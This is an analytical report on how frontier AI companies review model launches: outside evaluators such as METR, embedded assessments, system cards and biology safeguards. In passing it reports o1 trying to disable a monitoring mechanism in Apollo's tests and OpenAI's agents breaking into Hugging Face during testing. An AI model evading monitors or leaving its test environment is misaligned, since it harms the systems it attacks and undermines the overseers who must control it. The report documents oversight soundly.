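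All three companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which they disclose more to regulators than to the public. They send the EU's AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each covered model, but publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

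Neither SB 53 nor the code makes a company publish its reviewers' recommendations. A company can also limit what SB 53 enforces by writing a cautious legal document alongside a more ambitious voluntary one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of this in October 2026. He objected that its separate compliance framework was weaker than the RSP and contained nothing binding on models used inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

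### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders substantial material to check, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has done most of the checking. It began with the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After seeing additional non-public material, METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

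In October METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on misalignment, or models acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

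The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review, but readers shouldn't have to rely on its willingness to do so.

The terms then improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun working inside the company with employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Since April, Anthropic's management has also needed the LTBT's approval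 for its choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports.

METR's first high-access assessment, published in November, showed why access matters. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and calling a higher true figure plausible. Anthropic's policy calls for extra caution at about twice the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

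The public still has to take much of the review process on trust. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was still able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

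Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of the models. METR's two critical reviews that autumn came after Gyges wrote this, and they make it harder to believe that METR simply goes along with Anthropic. The point about access still holds, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

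### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed employees

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The promise came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR had helped investigate the break-in.

The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on that investigation. A week later the three wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to humans, and understood that senior staff supported this work. Wang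 had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had already asked OpenAI to remove, and says she reported it within minutes.

This is their own account of a disputed dismissal, and it does not establish that OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns. Their broader worry, which doesn't depend on who was right, is that colleagues will talk to outsiders less if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. Both the SAG and outside evaluators rely on staff to point out problems. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and write clear rules for working with outside organisations.

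On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that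 only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

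Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and that conclusion seems right.

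OpenAI's arrangement is very good in one respect. The SSC receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The SSC therefore gets evidence unfiltered by Leadership, and it needs such evidence to be a real check on a launch.

### Outside review at Google, and the White House accord

The closest equivalent at Google is a METR exercise from early 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the results, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically, so it did not check any particular Gemini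 launch.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. But an evaluator who studies a few models for six weeks does a different job from an auditor who checks whether the company followed its own rules.

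## How did the three handle actual launches from 2023 to 2025?

No public account of these launches describes a reviewer blocking or delaying a model. Review most clearly made a difference with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when OpenAI's SAG recommended treating it as dangerous in biology and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. But OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, and both OpenAI and Google released models without a system card. The comparison excludes GPT-4 because OpenAI released it in March 2023, nine months before it created the SAG.

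### GPT-4o and o1: the SAG's early reviews

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. One of the report's three anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

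A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had expected to be short of time, and in April it agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff also held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

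OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it gave executives an option besides a risky launch or no launch if a result was bad. But the plan could only work if somebody noticed the bad result, and the schedule reduced the time the SAG had to do so.

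OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, twelve weeks after launching the model. According to the card, the SAG recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. The highest of the four ratings set the overall grade, so GPT-4o counted as medium, the top grade the rules then allowed for release. The persuasion rating was borderline because GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

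The other results were further from any danger threshold. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges, and in 100 attempts it never completed a task that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. So the rush probably did not lead to the release of a dangerous model. Rushing still set a bad precedent, since nobody could be sure of these results before running the tests.

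METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after its text version was public, so their findings could not have influenced that launch. The system card's late publication is partly excusable, because much of the card covers voice features that OpenAI released later and that outside testers were still examining in late June.

The review of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, is better documented. OpenAI (2024) published the system card on 5 December 2024, the day it released the full version. The SAG rated o1 medium risk overall, with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged that it could not do the same for non-experts, who would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills.

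The SAG gave o1 the same grades with safeguards as without them, "to err on the side of caution". This was sensible, but it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing o1, because OpenAI could release a model graded medium. The safeguards included filtering dangerous material out of the training data, new rules for refusing weapons questions, and suspending users who misused the model.

Some of the outside evidence was weaker than it looks. METR tested an earlier version of o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used the tools incorrectly, so it did not treat its result as a good upper limit on what o1 could do. Apollo found that o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of tests that gave it a strong goal and a reason to do so. Apollo thought a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 was not good enough at acting on its own,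 but Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that risk directly.

In September 2024, when only a preview and a smaller version of o1 were out, OpenAI announced that the SSC had also reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. This is the only launch in this group where a board committee's involvement is on record. However, the SSC did this work before it became an independent committee, and Altman was a member until 2024.

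Complaints about rushed testing returned in 2025 with o3, the next major reasoning model. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the testing said some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI published a system card for o3, and the SAG reviewed the test results. o3 was the first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

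### Late and missing system cards

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google both published system cards weeks after launch. Outsiders therefore couldn't use the cards to decide whether to trust the models when they first got access. The delay also made it harder to tell whether the companies had finished their tests in time.

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated 25 February, some weeks after the first users got the tool. In the card, OpenAI says it carried out "rigorous safety testing" before the launch.

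Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Those two models came out two days after GPT-4.1. However, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) points out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had already reached medium risk. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level.

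OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a weaker model probably adds little danger if a stronger one has passed a full review. But a model that is weaker on average can still be better at one dangerous task, and finding out requires testing it. OpenAI usually records the SAG's view in the system card. GPT-4.1 has no system card, so the public can't tell whether the SAG looked at it.

When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it published some safety scores for the model on a new website. According to VentureBeat, the model gave safe responses to 99% of standard harmful requests but scored only 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. These scores are useful for measuring how often the model refuses, but they don't show how much it could help with a weapon if someone got past the refusals, which is what the Preparedness Framework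 is about.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case attracted more criticism because it involved the company's best model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. In July 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House promise almost certainly covered the new model.

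On 2 April, Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card about two weeks later, three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

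The dispute is over what counts as a release. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version. It published a longer report in late June. A preview label makes sense for a small trial, but Google had made this model publicly available and was offering it widely to American college students. Someone looking for dangerous help could use a preview as easily as a finished product, so Google should have published the safety information when it made the preview available.

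In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It had not answered when reporters asked about this testing in April.

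In its quoted replies, Google described its testing but did not say who approved the launch. The RSC or another body may have reviewed Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly. The public argument was entirely about documents, not the reviewers.

### Models that nobody could clear

By mid-2025 some models were good enough at biology that their developers could no longer show the models were below a threshold. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, closely resembles the hypothetical biology model used to explain the formal procedures. It can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user.

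The test results were mixed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent scored below the median PhD scientist at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. On questions about unwritten knowledge gained from laboratory work, it beat at least 80% of the PhD experts but did not beat their consensus answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

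Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a few seconds, without its usual long searches. Its scores fell below o3's on parts of two tests, so those results may understate what it could do.

OpenAI then had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found that it could cut days of research to minutes, and that graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would benefit most. It also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

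The SAG nevertheless recommended treating the agent as High in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI did so. Its reasoning was that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it without any single improvement looking important.

The High rating led to specific protections:

- OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that could be used for harm.
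- One automated classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked those conversations for dangerous content and could block it.
- OpenAI banned users who tried to make biological threats, and paid selected researchers to find jailbreaks that worked across many questions.

OpenAI reported that the agent's own training led it to answer safely 88% of the time on difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs. The second monitoring model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a test set that OpenAI had deliberately made hard. An attacker would have to get past both, but multiplying the two failure rates wouldn't reliably give the odds of that, because a trick that fools the agent may also fool the monitor.

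The SAG found these safeguards sufficient after reading a longer internal report. ChatGPT agent is the most complete public record of an SAG review, since OpenAI disclosed both of the SAG's findings and much of the evidence on the day of the launch. But an outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls its framework requires for a High model. The reviewer added that outsiders could hardly check such a claim anyway. In its next major launch, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology.

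#### Claude Opus 4 and the narrower security standard

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the RSP, this decision belonged to the CEO and the RSO.

In October 2024, Anthropic had outlined the protections it was building. It planned to vet customers who needed looser restrictions, and to use classifiers that could stop a dangerous answer while the model was still writing it. In a slower check afterward, a small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would then fix any jailbreaks they found, partly by retraining the classifiers.

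However, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard shortly before having to meet it. Until then, the only attackers excluded from the threats ASL-3 security had to cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could then meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights.

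Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and listed it publicly. Insider theft is very hard to prevent, and a standard that no company can meet isn't much use. But the timing looks bad, because a company that would have missed its own standard can comply by lowering it first, even if the model is no safer. The gap in protection against insiders matters a lot for a model that needs these safeguards, because the classifiers and monitoring do nothing once someone has stolen the weights.

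#### Claude Opus 4.5 and the AI research threshold

With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the difficulty extended from weapons to AI research. Anthropic's first threshold in this area was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

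Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that confidently ruling out this threshold was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the first report under this promise in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, which it judged to be below the threshold.

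This was a reasonable compromise because Anthropic did some of the work required when a model crosses the threshold, without declaring that one had. It was less cautious than the decision on Opus 4, when doubt alone was enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter protections. Reviewers' independence matters more when the evidence comes down to judgment, and the people judging here were the CEO and a co-founder.

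### Has a reviewer ever stopped a launch?

None of these cases shows the SAG, the RSO or the RSC stopping or postponing a release. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, the SSC, would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

The lack of public reports proves little, partly because the public mostly learns about models that were released. If a reviewer asked for another month of testing before a company had announced a release date, nobody outside the company would notice. For GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to launch an older version under the same name if the tests went badly, and users might never have known that a review had changed anything.

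A good review may also make a veto unnecessary. Staff who know that the SAG will ask about biology can build the monitoring in advance. OpenAI spent more than a year doing this before it launched ChatGPT agent. The SAG then approves the launch, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a committee that approves everything.

Still, the lack of public reports of blocked launches is some evidence, though weak, that they are rare. Employees told reporters about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, and news of reviewers stopping a major launch would probably have leaked too. The public record doesn't show whether reviewers rarely needed to stop a launch or rarely felt able to.

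### The 2026 system cards and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's newest system cards, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), cover the company's internal use of the models as well as their public launch. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

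The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a review covering only public release would not have prevented it. Reviewers depend on tests that push a model to show its most dangerous abilities, and those tests can cause harm if the model gets out of the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release, and rightly starts with keeping models in isolated environments during research. For capable agents, someone with the power to block a test needs to review the test environment before the test begins.
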